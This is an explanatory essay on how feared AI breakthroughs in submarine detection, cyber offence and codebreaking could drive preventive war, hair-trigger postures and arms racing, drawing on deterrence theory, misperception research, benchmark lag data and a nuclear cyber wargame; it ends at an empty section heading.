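# Preventive war and arms racing over a feared narrow AI breakthrough

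## Preventive war, first strikes and narrow AI: the basic terms

States have gone to war, put nuclear forces on alert and spent heavily on weapons because they believed a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Artificial intelligence gives states new advantages to fear in a rival's hands, such as a system that can break into military networks, find missile submarines or decipher secret codes. A *feared breakthrough* is a capability that a state believes its rival has or will soon have, whether or not the belief is true.

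Suppose that a government keeps most of its nuclear weapons on a few submarines, and its intelligence service reports that a rival's AI can now track them. The government has to decide how to respond without being able to check the report, because the rival will not show the system to anyone and a submarine's crew may not notice that it is being followed. If the report is true, the rival could sink the submarines in an afternoon. If it is false, an attack or a nuclear alert would frighten a rival that had done nothing new.

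A mild version of this happened in public in September 2025. Chen's *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%* described a study by engineers at a Chinese helicopter research institute. Their AI system combines readings from sonar buoys, underwater sensors and radar with data on water temperature and salinity, and would supposedly let only one submarine in 20 escape. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) reported that the figure came from computer simulations. Paul Schmitt of the US Naval War College told DW that a fully networked version of such a system currently seemed optimistic. Foreign navies reading the study had to judge for themselves how much of it was promotion rather than engineering.

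### Preventive war and preemptive strikes

A *preventive war* is an attack that a state launches now because it expects to be weaker later. A *preemptive strike* is an attack that a state launches because it thinks the other side is about to strike. The usual textbook case of preemption is from June 1967, when Egyptian forces were massing in Sinai and Israel, expecting an attack, destroyed much of Egypt's air force on the ground. In 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad, because Iraq might one day have used it to make a bomb. That raid was preventive, since no Iraqi attack was imminent.

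Leaders face different uncertainties when considering preemptive and preventive attacks. Mueller, Castillo and colleagues (2006) argued in *Striking First*, a RAND study, that a leader weighing either kind has to ask how much better it is to strike first than to be struck, and how certain the enemy's attack is. Before a preemptive strike, the doubt is mostly about present facts, such as whether enemy troops are preparing to attack or only exercising, and better spying can reduce it. Before a preventive attack, the doubt is mostly about the future, and spying can't remove all of it because the rival's leaders may not yet know what they will do. The law also treats the two differently, since the traditional test for anticipatory self-defence requires near-certain knowledge that an attack is imminent, which rules out preventive war.

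A submarine-tracking AI could prompt either kind of attack. A state might bomb a rival's laboratory years before the system worked, or it might fire during a crisis because it thought the rival was about to use the system. A preventive attack also does not have to be a war. Karl Mueller, the RAND study's first author, later used the term more loosely in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He included cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination, which are cheaper than war and easier to deny.

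### Why deterrence rests on the forces that survive

*Second-strike capability* is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. In the 1940s and 1950s the United States had more and better nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union and tried to keep that lead. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), as the lead shrank, US policy moved towards making retaliation certain, and from the early 1960s towards mutually assured destruction. This is the idea that neither side could win a nuclear war, so neither should start one.

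Under that logic, a warhead deters only if it would survive the enemy's first strike, and the number of warheads matters much less. China deters the United States with about 600 warheads to the American 3,700, by the count in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon gives the more extreme case of North Korea, which has 7 percent of the US population and a minuscule economy but is very hard to invade because of its nuclear weapons.

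A *disarming strike* is a first strike meant to destroy or paralyse the other side's nuclear forces so that it cannot retaliate. A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes it easy to see what such a strike depends on. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the strike succeeds, $D$ the damage from retaliation if it fails, $I$ the cost of mounting it, and $V$ the value to the attacker of success. If waiting is safe, striking pays only when $V$ is greater than

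$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

If $I$ is ignored and $D$ is set at 1,000 units, an attacker with a one-in-ten chance of success needs a prize worth more than 9,000. The threshold falls to 1,000 at even odds, about 111 at 90 percent and about 10 at 99 percent. It comes close to zero only when the attacker is nearly certain of destroying all the target's weapons. A few submarines that nobody can find make that very unlikely, and so keep the threshold high. Mueller, Castillo and colleagues likewise concluded that, in any but the most desperate circumstances, an attacker would need to destroy all the weapons of a state that already has nuclear arms.

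Two qualifications matter for AI. The attacker acts on its own estimate of $\pi$, which may be wrong, and the formula assumes that waiting is safe. A state that expects its rival to disarm it next week cannot assume this, and the less safe waiting looks, the smaller the prize that justifies striking first. False beliefs can therefore do harm whether the attacker overrates its own chances or the defender overrates the attacker's.

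A disarming strike can target *nuclear command and control* instead of the weapons themselves. This is the system of people, sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders receive warning and order or withhold nuclear use. If an attacker could disable it, intact missiles might stay in their silos because no launch order reached them. Fearon points out that such paralysis would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. Leaders have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and weigh a response, according to AI Frontiers. A leader who doubts that the system will survive the first explosion has a reason to decide sooner.

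Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, stresses that deterrence works through the adversary's perception. Perceptions go wrong most easily when the same equipment can serve for defence and attack. In a *security dilemma*, steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond in kind. For example, the US Navy tested AI-powered sonar against submarines during the 2026 Rim of the Pacific exercise, as Peck (2026) reported in *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*. A fleet needs such equipment to protect its ships from torpedoes, but a rival's admirals will, and should, ask what it could do to their missile submarines.

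### Narrow AI and the three feared capabilities

A *narrow AI system* is one that someone uses for its very high ability at one kind of task, such as finding software flaws or sorting sonar signals. *General AI*, or AGI, matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines narrow AI by what a system can do rather than by how it is used, as AI whose functions remain restricted to specific domains. For questions of war and peace, the use matters more. A language model that can also write poems counts as narrow when an intelligence agency uses it to find holes in a rival's air-defence network, because the rival fears that one ability.

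Neither kind is a weapon by itself. Lonergan, following the political scientist Michael Horowitz, compares AI to electricity, a technology that makes other things work. A program that detects a submarine's sound in ocean noise needs hydrophones to supply the data and torpedoes to attack the submarine, so a government assessing a rival's breakthrough has to assess that hardware too.

Three capabilities come up most often, and each bears on whether a state can retaliate or keep its plans secret:

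- *Cyber offence* threatens command and control, and perhaps the early-warning sensors and the weapons as well.
- *Submarine detection* threatens the ballistic missile submarine, which carries long-range nuclear missiles and depends on staying hidden. For Britain, whose nuclear weapons all go to sea on four such boats, that is the entire deterrent.
- *Codebreaking* would let a rival read orders, positions and intentions. It destroys nothing, but it could tell an attacker where to aim and when the victim was least ready.

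The capabilities can also support one another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, worry that AI-based intelligence work in general could reveal the positions of warheads, land-based missiles and submarines, greatly reducing the risk of retaliation after a strike. Some lists also include a leak-proof missile defence, though it would depend at least as much on interceptors as on software.

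### From a signal to a response

Several steps separate the intelligence report from the government's reaction, and the process can stop at any of them. It begins with a *signal*, such as a journal article, a defector's story, a minister's boast or an unexplained network intrusion. The government then forms a *belief* about what the rival can do now or will soon be able to do. Next, it makes a separate *judgement about the future balance*. It may fully believe in the submarine tracker and still expect to cope by building quieter boats, putting missiles on trucks or acquiring the same AI a year later. It may also conclude that it will be at the rival's mercy and could not trust any promise of restraint (theorists call this a commitment problem).

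A government that reaches the gloomier conclusion has three main responses:

- It can *attack*, preventively or preemptively.
- It can adopt a *hair-trigger posture*, arranging its nuclear forces and procedures so that it can launch them within minutes on warning.
- It can start a *crash programme*, a hurried and heavily funded effort to match or counter the supposed capability.

The state can choose two of these options at once. Its rival will see at least part of what it does, and that becomes a new signal. The security dilemma applies here again, because a state that puts its missiles on alert out of fear looks much like one preparing to fire them.

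Because belief and fact can come apart, there are four cases to keep separate.

| | The state believes in the capability | The state does not believe in it |
|---|---|---|
| **The capability is real** | The fear is sound. Much depends on whether countermeasures arrive before the rival can use its advantage. | The state keeps a posture that no longer protects it, and the rival may come to think that a disarming strike would work. |
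| **The capability is unreal** | The state attacks, goes on alert or spends heavily against a threat that does not exist. The rival sees real preparations and may answer them. | Nothing happens. |

The left-hand column is the difficult one because the government making the decision can't tell its two cases apart. If it could, it would not hold the false belief. The American belief in a "missile gap" in the late 1950s and the Soviet fears of a NATO surprise attack in 1983 belong in the lower left cell. A present-day belief that AI has made the oceans transparent would belong there too, because the laws of physics, for now, keep the seas far from transparent, according to Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026).

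The table leaves out degrees of belief. A government that gives the report a one-in-five chance of being true might still act on it if the alternative were losing its deterrent. How far it would go is disputed. Fearon thinks a deliberate first strike is unlikely even from a leader who believes the odds have improved, and worries more about each side's fear of the other in a crisis or the first days of a war. Rendall and colleagues likewise think that unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to strike in a crisis.

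### What carries over from the debate about general AI

Rendall and colleagues note that international relations scholars who write about AI and war have mostly studied narrow AI. Most recent writing on preventive war, however, concerns general AI, including most of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines whether the prospect of AGI could tempt states to fight. Each of these arguments needs checking before anyone applies it to a single capability, because some are weaker in that case and others are stronger.

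The bleakest argument is weaker for narrow AI. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the first state to reach AGI dominates the other in every domain, so the loser has no second strike and gains no safety by waiting. An AI that tracks submarines would not give a state that dominance over a rival that also has missiles in silos and bombers on runways. The rival could still retaliate, so $D$ stays in the formula and waiting remains a reasonable choice.

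Some arguments that preventive war is unlikely are also weaker for narrow AI. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either the United States or China would go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless, and they expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Neither argument applies to a machine that is openly meant to hunt submarines and that navies already use in exercises at sea. A narrow breakthrough would bring a smaller advantage than AGI, but a defence ministry will find it much easier to believe in.

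Fearon's case for the durability of deterrence applies best to narrow AI, since he stretches the term AGI to cover everything from current machine learning to superintelligence. If hidden and well-dispersed nuclear forces can survive a superintelligent opponent, they can presumably survive one with AI that is only very good at sonar detection. However, a frightened government acts on what it thinks an attacker could achieve, which may differ from the actual capabilities Fearon analyzes.

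## Why a rival's AI capability is easy to misjudge

A rival's software is harder to assess than its missiles or bombers. Missile silos and bombers are large objects that take years to build, and outsiders know roughly what they can do, but none of this is true of software. From the early 1960s, American analysts could estimate how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had by counting silos in satellite photographs. Even counting visible weapons could mislead, however. At an air show near Moscow in 1955, Soviet bombers reportedly flew past the guests, circled out of sight and flew past again, leading Western observers to overestimate the size of the fleet.

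### What an intelligence service can and cannot see

Analysts can estimate a rival's computing capacity from satellite photographs of its data centres, power lines and cooling plant. Shipping and company records show some chip purchases. Job advertisements, published papers and the movements of well-known researchers suggest what the rival is working on. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds developers' published test results and their machines' energy use to this list.

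The visible signs of a rival's AI capability are mostly inputs, such as chips. A building full of chips could be used to train a chatbot, forecast the weather or train a model to detect submarines in ocean noise, and satellite images would not show which. The differences are in the data, the code and the trained parameters, which fit on a few disks. Kreps, writing about AGI, points out that inspectors could count nuclear systems because they were hardware, whereas a developer can copy code, hide it or disclose only part of it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to see a country's military and economic secrets.

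Developers also keep some models private. Miles Brundage recalls in his chapter that around 2023 companies sometimes held a model back for many months before releasing it. By 2025 they were releasing models after only days or weeks of outside testing, partly because of competition. A navy or an intelligence agency has no customers and never has to release its models. Public models therefore show only the minimum a rival can do, and outsiders have to guess how much more is possible.

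Even full access to a rival's AI might not show how capable it is. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise, often inaccurate and short on scientific rigour. A state also cannot rehearse a disarming strike against a real opponent, so the rival's own admirals may not know how well their submarine tracker works against crews trying to evade it.

### Benchmarks and boasts

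Much of the public evidence about AI models comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored questions or tasks. The choice of benchmark can greatly change the estimated gap between models. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks to compare open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's service. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks, and eight to ten months behind on the eight that kept their questions private. One likely reason is that developers can train for a test they have seen, whether or not they mean to. Tests also go out of date, and SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, divides its comparison into eras because a single fixed set of tests would mislead across generations of models.

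No public benchmark measures whether an AI system can track a submarine across an ocean. Foreign analysts have little evidence of that kind of ability beyond what the developer announces, and both companies and states have reasons to exaggerate.

It is hard to know how far to discount a rival's claims about its own AI. When the Beijing start-up Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks", as *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported. A successor, K3.1 Pro, followed in October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Moonshot's own tests put it about level with two leading American models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The outside testing firm Artificial Analysis roughly confirmed this, giving K3.1 Pro 55 points, compared with 53 for GPT-6 Astra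 and 58 for Opus 5.5. Without that score, a sceptic might reasonably have discounted the company's claims, because *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) covered the launch together with allegations about paid influencers. Anyone with an account could try K3.1 Pro on the day it came out, but outsiders cannot test a rival navy's submarine tracker in this way.

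### Why the two sides do not simply compare notes

Both governments would suffer from a war fought over a mistake, so they have a reason to exchange information. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why they often can't. It starts from the puzzle that war is costly, so there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting.

In his example two states are dividing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If both expect an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less the cost), and any split that gives each side more than $30 is better for both. If each is certain of winning, war is worth $80 to each, and no division of $100 can satisfy them. More generally, let $p$ be state A's estimate of its own chance of winning, $r$ state B's estimate of its own chance, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ the costs of war as shares of the prize. A deal that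 both accept exists only if

$$p + r \le 1 + c_A + c_B$$

The right-hand side in the example is 1.4, so two states that each put their own chances at 65 percent could still settle, but at 75 percent they could not.

Nuclear war would do more harm than almost any prize is worth, so two states that can both retaliate have plenty of room for a deal even if they disagree about who would win. A supposed breakthrough is dangerous because it can change both who a government expects to win and how much harm it expects to suffer. A government convinced that it can destroy all the other side's submarines expects to suffer little in a war.

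Fearon then asks how rational leaders could disagree about their chances. Two such leaders with the same facts should reach the same estimate, so their disagreement must come from *private information*, which is what each side knows about its own forces and the other does not. They could share it, but they have an incentive to misrepresent it. A state may exaggerate its strength to deter an attack or win concessions. It may hide its strength if revealing it would help the enemy prepare or would spoil a first strike. A weak state can make the same announcement as a strong one, so the other side cannot learn which it faces from an announcement alone. Costly acts such as mobilising troops are more convincing, but they can themselves bring war closer.

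The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 is his main example of misjudged strength. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how far a decade of reform had improved its army. The Japanese government was willing to compromise, and might have got better terms if the Russians had known all this. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely.

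Many AI capabilities would put their owner in the same position as Japan. A state that proves it can break into a rival's network shows the rival which vulnerability to fix. If it reveals where a rival's submarine is, the rival's engineers learn which boat is too loud. States therefore have good reason to hide real breakthroughs, while a bluff may take only a press release. A state without a breakthrough cannot prove that it lacks one, because inspectors who find nothing on one set of servers can't rule out a breakthrough on another.

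Fearon's theory leaves out a source of disagreement that is probably just as important for AI. Two analysts may read the same benchmark scores and the same sonar paper and still differ about what they mean for a war at sea. Fearon accepts that complexity can cause such disagreement, but he treats it as a limit on people's reasoning, not as a fully rational cause of war. His conditions also do not predict which disputes end in war, and nuclear rivals have misjudged one another's weapons many times without fighting. Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and that explaining an individual war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

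### How expectations shape the reading of evidence

Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, proposed that decision-makers fit new information into the theories they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous. He drew partly on an experiment with playing cards, some of which had the colours of their suits reversed. People took longer to recognise the altered cards and at first often mistook them for normal ones. Evidence about a rival's software is far more ambiguous than a playing card, so how a government interprets it will depend heavily on what the government already thinks of the rival.

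Jervis did not consider it foolish to fit new facts into an existing theory, since nobody can revise a theory every time an odd fact turns up. Winston Churchill and Neville Chamberlain both interpreted each Nazi move to fit what they already believed about Hitler, and the main difference was that Churchill's beliefs were right.

However, the errors tend to exaggerate the threat. Jervis thought that statesmen more often imagine a hostile plan than overlook a real one. Some officials see it as their job to suspect every other state, and leaders think they are playing it safe when they assume the worst. Budgets can also give agencies a reason to exaggerate, since a cyber command that warns of a rival's breakthrough strengthens its own case for funding. Similarly, the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, produced some of the highest estimates of the Soviet missile force in the late 1950s.

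Assuming the worst can still be a sensible policy. As Jervis noted, a leader has to weigh how much harm each possible mistake would do, and may decide that an unnecessary arms race is less harmful than misplaced trust. That reasoning works for deciding how quiet to make the next submarine but works badly for deciding whether to attack, because acting on a false alarm may then be the most harmful mistake. An assumption that planners adopted for designing submarines can still end up in a briefing on whether to attack.

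Jervis also found that governments see other states as more centralised and coordinated than they are. This mistake is easy to make with AI, since private companies do much of the most advanced work. A start-up's publicity campaign, a research institute's paper on submarine detection and a navy's order for sonar buoys may be unrelated, but a foreign analyst could easily see them as parts of one plan.

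In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) argued that a state is especially likely to strike if it believes that it can win now, that diplomacy offers little and that its military position will get worse. These beliefs are logically separate, but Jervis suspected that they are linked in practice, because leaders who are pessimistic about the future may talk themselves into believing in a quick victory so as to have some way out. A government that expects a rival's AI breakthrough is already pessimistic in this way, so it may also talk itself into believing that it can win now.

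### A worked example: three signs and one cause

Suppose an intelligence agency puts the chance that a rival has a working submarine tracker at 5 percent (an invented figure). It then notices that the rival's sonar researchers have stopped publishing. This is a reasonable sign to watch for. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, and he correctly concluded that the work had become secret.

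This example assumes that the researchers would fall silent 80 percent of the time if the rival had the tracker and 20 percent of the time if it did not. Out of 1,000 such rivals, 50 would have the tracker, and 40 of those would go silent. Of the 950 without it, 190 would also go silent. The tracker exists in 40 of these 230 cases of silence, or about 17 percent. Silence should therefore more than triple the agency's estimate from 5 percent, but the agency should still think that the tracker probably does not exist.

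The agency then learns that the rival has bought an unusual number of chips and that a naval laboratory has new guards. Each sign has the same 80 and 20 percent probabilities as the first. Expressed as odds, the agency's estimate started at 1 to 19, and each independent sign multiplies it by 4 (80 divided by 20). Three signs bring it to 64 to 19, or about 77 percent.

But all three signs could have one innocent cause. The rival's government may have decided to move all publicly funded AI work, including weather forecasting, into a few large, guarded centres. In that case, the second and third signs would be expected once the first had appeared, so they would add no further evidence of a tracker. The middle column below assumes a partial link, in which each further sign has a 50% chance of appearing if there is no tracker, instead of 20%.

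| Signs seen | All independent | Partly linked | One innocent cause explains all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 46% | 25% | 17% |
| 3 | 77% | 35% | 17% |

An agency that sees three signs and treats them as independent will tell its government that the tracker very likely exists. If it also knew about the research centres, it would put the odds at nearly five to one against the tracker existing.

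Selective attention can do as much damage, because analysts tend to write about the indicators they saw rather than those that did not appear. If the agency watches ten independent indicators of this kind, there is about a 32 percent chance that three or more will appear even if the rival has nothing. If only three appear, the absence of the other seven should push the estimated probability that the tracker exists far below the original 5 percent.

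The result also depends on the starting estimate. An agency that began with a pessimistic estimate of 20 percent would reach 50 percent after one sign and 94 percent after three independent ones. In any real case, the figures of 80 and 20 percent for the signs' reliability would also be guesses, because no agency has a long record of AI breakthroughs and false alarms to calculate them from.

### Disbelief in a real breakthrough

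A government can also be too sceptical. If it regards military AI as mostly hype and initially puts the chance of a rival breakthrough at one in a thousand, the same three independent signs raise its estimate only to 6 percent.

Even a correct warning may be misunderstood. Jervis recounts that on 27 November 1941 Washington told General Short in Hawaii to expect "hostile action", meaning an attack from outside, but Short was preoccupied with sabotage and thought the warning referred to that. Governments also misjudge what new methods of fighting can achieve, even when they can see the equipment. Jervis notes that few people expected the German blitzkrieg to defeat France in 1940.

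Rendall and colleagues expect leaders to dismiss AI warnings as science fiction because concrete evidence and experience are lacking, but this expectation is mostly about superintelligence. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests that China could be caught off guard because more influential figures there than in America seem to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Delaney adds that spies can follow a new technology's development much more easily than anyone can predict its effects. This is also true of narrow AI. A navy might know exactly which sonar program its rival uses and still underestimate what the program can do once it is connected to thousands of sensors.

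Disbelief may sometimes prevent war. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare point out that a state that doesn't know it is insecure may refrain from a war it would otherwise have started. But that state also delays repairs, which leaves its submarines exposed. Rendall and colleagues worry that a government whose networks a rival has secretly compromised could enter a confrontation without knowing it, and that both sides might then go to war expecting to do well. The state may also learn the truth in the middle of a crisis, when it has the least time to check it and it is too late to protect the submarines.

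### How long an AI lead lasts

Some analysts think that misjudgements won't last long because spies, leaks and imitators will soon close the gap between rivals. Brundage argues that AI companies are far from able to stop a capable state from stealing their models, so other countries will stay close behind the United States, limited mainly by their supply of computing power. Delaney also doubts that American security can stop China from following technical progress inside US projects. A country that is behind but expects to catch up quickly has less reason to attack.

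The best public evidence on the length of leads compares open models with the most advanced closed ones. *Open-weight models* collects estimates by the research group Epoch AI. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) gives results from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days open models took to match closed models' earlier scores.

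| Published | Source | Ability and models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General, leading open models | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General, leading open models | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
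| December 2026 | Raschka | General, Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |

All of these leads are months, not years. AISI had measured a wider gap in cyber, of 6 to 10 months, through most of 2025. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concluded that the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) were right to assume that governments can no longer keep strong AI hacking tools from hostile users.

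These figures are only a rough guide to the distance between countries. GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi are Chinese, but Ergo is American and further behind than Kimi, so part of the gap is between open and closed models rather than between countries. The figures also cover only models the public can use. A submarine tracker may depend on years of classified sonar recordings and sensors fixed to the seabed, neither of which a rival can download. A lead in such a system could last much longer than a lead in chatbots.

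A lead of a few months weakens the case for a preventive war, since the state that is behind need not fear permanent inferiority. Such a lead is less reassuring in a crisis, which can begin and end before the other side catches up. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days. A government that thinks its rival has a six-month advantage may also expect the rival to use it before it runs out.

Fast copying also does little to correct a belief in a capability that does not exist. A state can learn what a real submarine tracker does by stealing or imitating it. If the tracker is imaginary, spies will find nothing, and a worried government may conclude that the rival has hidden it well.

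## Fear of a cyber-attack capability

An AI that breaks into networks is the easiest of the three feared capabilities to believe in, because governments regularly find that foreign spies have broken into their computers. The worst fear is that a rival has found a way into nuclear command and control.

### From a software flaw to a launch order

An AI system that finds software flaws cannot stop a missile by itself. It first has to find a flaw in a program that the rival's military or one of its suppliers uses, and work out how to exploit it. The attacker then has to get from the computer running that program to one that matters, learn how the surrounding system works and stay hidden, perhaps for years. Finally, the attack has to succeed at the right moment, without a rehearsal on the real system. Most public evidence about AI hacking concerns the first of these steps.

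Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, divide a nuclear command system into four parts: the sensors that give warning, the centres where leaders can order a launch, the nuclear forces, and the communications that connect them. An intruder in one of these parts could do several kinds of harm:

- *Blind early warning.* If radar and satellite data stopped arriving, or showed an empty sky, leaders might learn of an attack only when the first warheads landed. A state that relied on launch on warning would lose that option.
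- *Cut or forge orders.* Crews with working missiles might never receive the order to fire, or might receive a false order to stand down.
- *Lie hidden until a crisis.* The intruder might do nothing for years except keep its access. The target would go on threatening a retaliation that it could no longer carry out.

The idea is older than modern AI. During the Cold War, an East German intelligence officer obtained documents on a secret American programme called CANOPY WING. According to Gartzke and Lindsay, its purported methods included blocking Soviet communications just before an attack and using computer-simulated voices to send false commands to Soviet submarines. Since the disruption would have been temporary, they doubt that anyone would have used such methods without also striking the Soviet weapons. The attacker would also have had only one chance, because Soviet repairs would have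 made much of its knowledge useless. A state whose command system comes under cyberattack therefore has good reason to expect a missile strike.

### Why a cyber advantage breeds fear

A state loses little by showing its nuclear weapons to an enemy. Soviet leaders paraded missiles through Red Square, and knowing about those missiles did not help the United States stop them. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that this openness kept the peace as much as terror did, because each side could see roughly how much it would lose in a war.

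Proving that a cyber weapon works shows the rival what to repair. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but patches defeated it within weeks of its discovery. Gartzke and Lindsay therefore conclude that cyber operations are much better for winning a war than for warning an enemy.

A state that can secretly block a rival's launch orders may press on in a crisis because it believes the rival's nuclear threats are empty, while the rival still expects the first state to back down. A cautious government may also doubt its own deterrent even if nobody has tampered with it, since a network with a well-hidden intruder looks the same as a clean one.

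Spying makes this worse, because spying and sabotage require much the same access. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that states have reasons to enter a rival's nuclear command system both to gather intelligence in peacetime and to disable its forces in war. A state might break in only to check that the rival was not preparing to launch, but technicians who found the unknown program in their nuclear network would have to guess what it was for.

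Many of these networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces, which adds a further problem. American early-warning satellites, for example, watch for nuclear missiles and help defend against conventional ones. Acton (2018) warns in *Escalation Through Entanglement* that attacks on such shared systems in a conventional war could lead to unplanned nuclear use. In what he calls "misinterpreted warning", the target mistakes a conventional attack on its sensors for preparation for a nuclear attack. In the "damage-limitation window", the target fears that it will soon lose its ability to limit the harm from a nuclear war, for instance by intercepting missiles, and feels pressure to act while it still can. Acton also warns that a state could mistake cyber espionage in these systems for a destructive attack.

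AI could make such accidents more likely if an automated intruder spread into a shared network and its operators didn't know the network had a nuclear role. It is harder to judge how Beijing or Moscow would interpret the intrusion. Almost everyone in the debate was American when the Carnegie Endowment asked Russian and Chinese teams to study the risk.

Technicians search their networks hardest during a crisis, so that is when they are most likely to find an intruder that has been there for years. A frightened government may then mistake an old spying operation for the first move of an attack. Gartzke and Lindsay worry more about intrusions that go undetected. They think a discovery could also calm the crisis, because a government that learns its position is weaker than it thought may decide to compromise.

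### A wargame with 580 players

No government has publicly faced this situation, so the best evidence on how people might react comes from a wargame. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) divided 580 players into 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state. In the first scenario, a neighbour of equal strength seized a disputed region. In the second, the neighbour invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces.

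The researchers randomly gave some teams an *exploit*, a cyber tool that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for a time. They told other teams that they had a *vulnerability*, meaning that the neighbour had the same tool to use against them. The remaining teams had both or neither.

| The team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
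|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Fear of the neighbour's tool did not push teams into striking first. Among players whose team had only the vulnerability, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second thought it had made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would work. The teams that thought they could disable the enemy took the greatest risks. In the second scenario, 39 of the 43 teams that planned to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces included a cyberattack on its command system. Nearly a third of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway, which suggests that people overrate such tools even when they haven't been told they have one.

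Some of the vulnerable teams also took the dangerous step of handing launch authority to junior commanders or to an automatic system, to make sure they could still retaliate. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. Under such an order, a network failure that looked like sabotage could start a nuclear war.

The results for nuclear use rest on only about eight teams. Each team made a single move against an opponent that did not respond, and the stakes were not real. Even so, the game is evidence against the simple idea that a frightened state strikes first. It gives more reason to worry about a state that believes its own AI has gained access to the enemy's networks than about a state that fears such an attack.

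### Why a disarming cyber strike would probably fail

The exploit in the game was deliberately stronger than anything likely to exist. Schneider and colleagues think a single tool could have such an effect only if the target had built a highly centralised command system with very few backups. Lindsay writes that the difficulty of secretly controlling such a system from a distance "cannot be overstated".

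Such an attack would be difficult partly because the most sensitive military networks do not connect to the internet. Old hardware can also make an attack harder, because few human hackers or AI systems have much experience with it. Until 2019 the United States used eight-inch floppy disks in a computer system that carried messages to its nuclear forces. Some backups are not electronic, so a software flaw cannot alter them. Each British prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commanders of the missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

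Backups quickly reduce an attacker's chances. Suppose that a launch order can travel by four separate routes and that an attacker has a 90 percent chance of blocking each one. The chance of blocking all four is 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 66 percent. If retaliation would inflict a loss of 1,000 units, as before, and everything else goes perfectly, the prize needed to justify a disarming strike rises from about 111 to about 520. But this assumes that the routes fail independently. If all four run the same program, one flaw could let an attacker block them all, and the threshold would fall back to about 111. A state that fears AI hacking therefore gains more from running a different system on each route than from using its best system on all four.

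None of these protections is complete. Stuxnet reached its target even though the Iranian plant was not connected to the internet. In 1979 an American task group found US warning and communications systems "fragile", and an audit in 2015 still found gaps. The United States is also replacing old analogue equipment with digital technology, in a modernisation effort that began in 2017 and devotes more than $77 billion to the work, according to Schneider and colleagues. Gartzke and Lindsay write that newer nuclear states such as North Korea may be easier targets.

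A target can reasonably worry about a cyber strike even if it would be a poor plan for the attacker, because a single unexplained weakness is enough to cause alarm.

### Claude Mythos Preview

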